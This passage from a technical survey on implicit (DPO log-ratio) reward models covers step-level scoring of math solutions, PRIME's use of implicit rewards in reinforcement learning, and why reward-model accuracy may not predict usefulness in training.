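This average gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to finish a solution with a reward of 1 or −1. The ordinary average is 0, but $q_k$ is 0.43 at $\beta=1$ and 0.97 at $\beta=0.05$, the value used in the experiments. A small $\beta$ therefore makes a step's score depend mostly on its best possible continuation.

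The identity also holds for any pair of language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the implicit reward of complete responses, but not that this reward is accurate, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions that the same model had written. They tried DPO and three other losses that can use the same log-ratio reward. One of these, cross-entropy, predicts whether a single solution is correct and needs no pairs. To test the trained models as scorers, they had three language models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each scorer then picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. They also had the trained models solve the problems directly.

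| Scorer | Accuracy when picking solutions | Accuracy when solving directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before training | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward, NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Implicit reward, KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% | – |

DPO's implicit reward picked solutions 2.6 points more accurately than Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version of the implicit reward. Extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the DPO version. Three existing explicit reward models that score whole responses reached only about 47%, but they were trained on different data. The experiment did not include the closest comparison, an explicit reward model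 trained on the same solutions and correctness labels.

In the second column, DPO produced the best scorer but the worst problem solver, whose accuracy was almost 20 points lower than before training. This fits the earlier proof that an implicit reward can rank responses well even when its model cannot write good ones.

### When the reference model can be left out

On these mathematics problems, removing the reference model after training barely changed how well the scores picked solutions. Leaving it out of training as well gave an average of about 50.3%. But RM-Bench accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points without the reference model.

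Yuan and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already assigns higher probabilities to good steps than to bad ones. Subtracting its log-probability can then hurt, because a good step that has a high probability under both models gets little reward. As measured by the reference log-ratio $c$, the reference model already ranks many of the candidates correctly, so the rankings from the trained model and the implicit reward seldom conflict. The candidates also answer the same problem in similar styles, whereas RM-Bench deliberately mixes short and long responses.

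The same reasoning may help explain the low *RMGAP* scores. An instruction-tuned reference model already favors formal text when a prompt asks for it, and the implicit reward subtracts this preference. Another scorer on *RMGAP* uses the log-probabilities of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with no reference model and reaches a pairwise accuracy of 61.3%, above both DPO models. This scorer uses a different base model and gives the first few tokens most of the weight, so the comparison is only suggestive. Scoring Tulu-3-8B-DPO with and without its reference model would test this explanation directly.

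### Implicit step rewards in reinforcement learning

PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), uses these step scores in reinforcement learning. The language model writes several solutions to each problem, and an automatic check labels each final answer as right or wrong. During training, PRIME uses these labels to update the implicit reward model, which therefore keeps learning from the kind of text it has to score. PRIME then adds the token-level rewards to the reward for a correct answer and compares each solution with the others for the same problem (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

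Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report an average improvement of 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model on several reasoning benchmarks. Their final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. These results show that the training method works as a whole, but much of the gain could come from reinforcement learning on correct answers, which does not require an implicit reward.

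Later work has moved beyond mathematics. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) derives step rewards for machine translation from preferences between complete translations. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) treats each action of an AI agent as a step and learns from pairs of complete runs with a DPO-style loss. Because it compares runs, the method also works on tasks whose outcome isn't simply right or wrong, which PRIME can't handle. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation and notes that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalize poorly.

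*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) traces part of this weakness to training on final-answer labels, which constrain only the sum of the step rewards. If a correct two-step solution has a total reward of 2, the loss is the same whether the steps receive 1 and 1 or 5 and −3. The model may therefore reward a formatting habit that is common in correct solutions instead of the step that made the solution correct.

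Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every position, so that $\beta$ times the average log-ratio per token up to that position predicts whether the finished solution will be correct. They tested this with Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model than Yuan and colleagues used.

| Reward model | Finding errors in solutions (ProcessBench F1) | Picking solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO implicit reward | 27.8 | 25.1% |
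| Implicit process reward, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 26.3% |
| Log-ratio trained at every position | 39.1 | 28.1% |

The change helped much more with finding errors than with picking complete solutions, so an implicit reward can score whole solutions passably while assigning credit to the wrong steps. The improved version is still a log-ratio, so the log-ratio form cannot be the only cause of the poor step scores.

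Implicit rewards appear to do best when the text they score resembles their training data and the labels are exact. PRIME meets both conditions by retraining the reward model on new solutions with checked answers. Mathematical tasks alone do not explain the good results, since implicit rewards scored low on ProcessBench, which also consists of mathematics. Gao and colleagues attribute those low scores partly to a change of format, because the reward models were trained on one model's solutions and then tested on solutions laid out differently. Yuan and colleagues' DPO scorer also did better on familiar text. It led Math-Shepherd by 4.1 points on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had written all the training solutions, but by only 2.8 points on those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 1.0 on those from Mistral.

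### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better language model, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 100 would leave accuracy unchanged, but RLHF with the same $\beta$ would then keep the language model much closer to its reference model. Implicit rewards could likewise be at a disadvantage in training even where accuracy is equal, because Razin and colleagues measured smaller reward differences for them, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) links small differences to slow reinforcement learning.

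A reward model can also become less confident while still ranking responses correctly. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure how much a reward model's preference for the better response weakens after changes such as typing errors or new formatting. They report that these weaknesses affect the models trained with the reward. An accuracy score would miss any weakness that does not reverse a ranking.

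Liu and colleagues compared the benchmark accuracy of four explicit reward models with the performance of language models trained on their scores with PPO. The language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety had a correlation of 0.55 ($p=0.07$) with RM-Bench accuracy and 0.21 ($p=0.51$) with RewardBench accuracy. Four reward models are too few for a firm estimate, and the researchers used different RM-Bench scores for different tasks. Even the higher correlation would leave about 70% of the variation in performance unexplained.

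How training uses a reward also matters. The DICE paper also ran PPO on Zephyr with Zephyr's implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, and the win rate without length control fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. One round of DICE, which used the same implicit reward to label pairs, had reached 19.0%. The PPO run used standard settings with little tuning and had no matching run with an explicit reward, so the small gain may not be due to the implicit reward.

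In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a better reward did produce a better language model. Reinforcement learning with the DPO implicit reward reached 14.0% accuracy on reasoning problems, averaged over eight attempts, compared with 16.3% for their reward trained at every position. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate step-level reward models by their effect on the language model trained with them. To compare implicit and explicit rewards this way, researchers would train both on the same pairs, then use each to train the same language model with the same algorithm.
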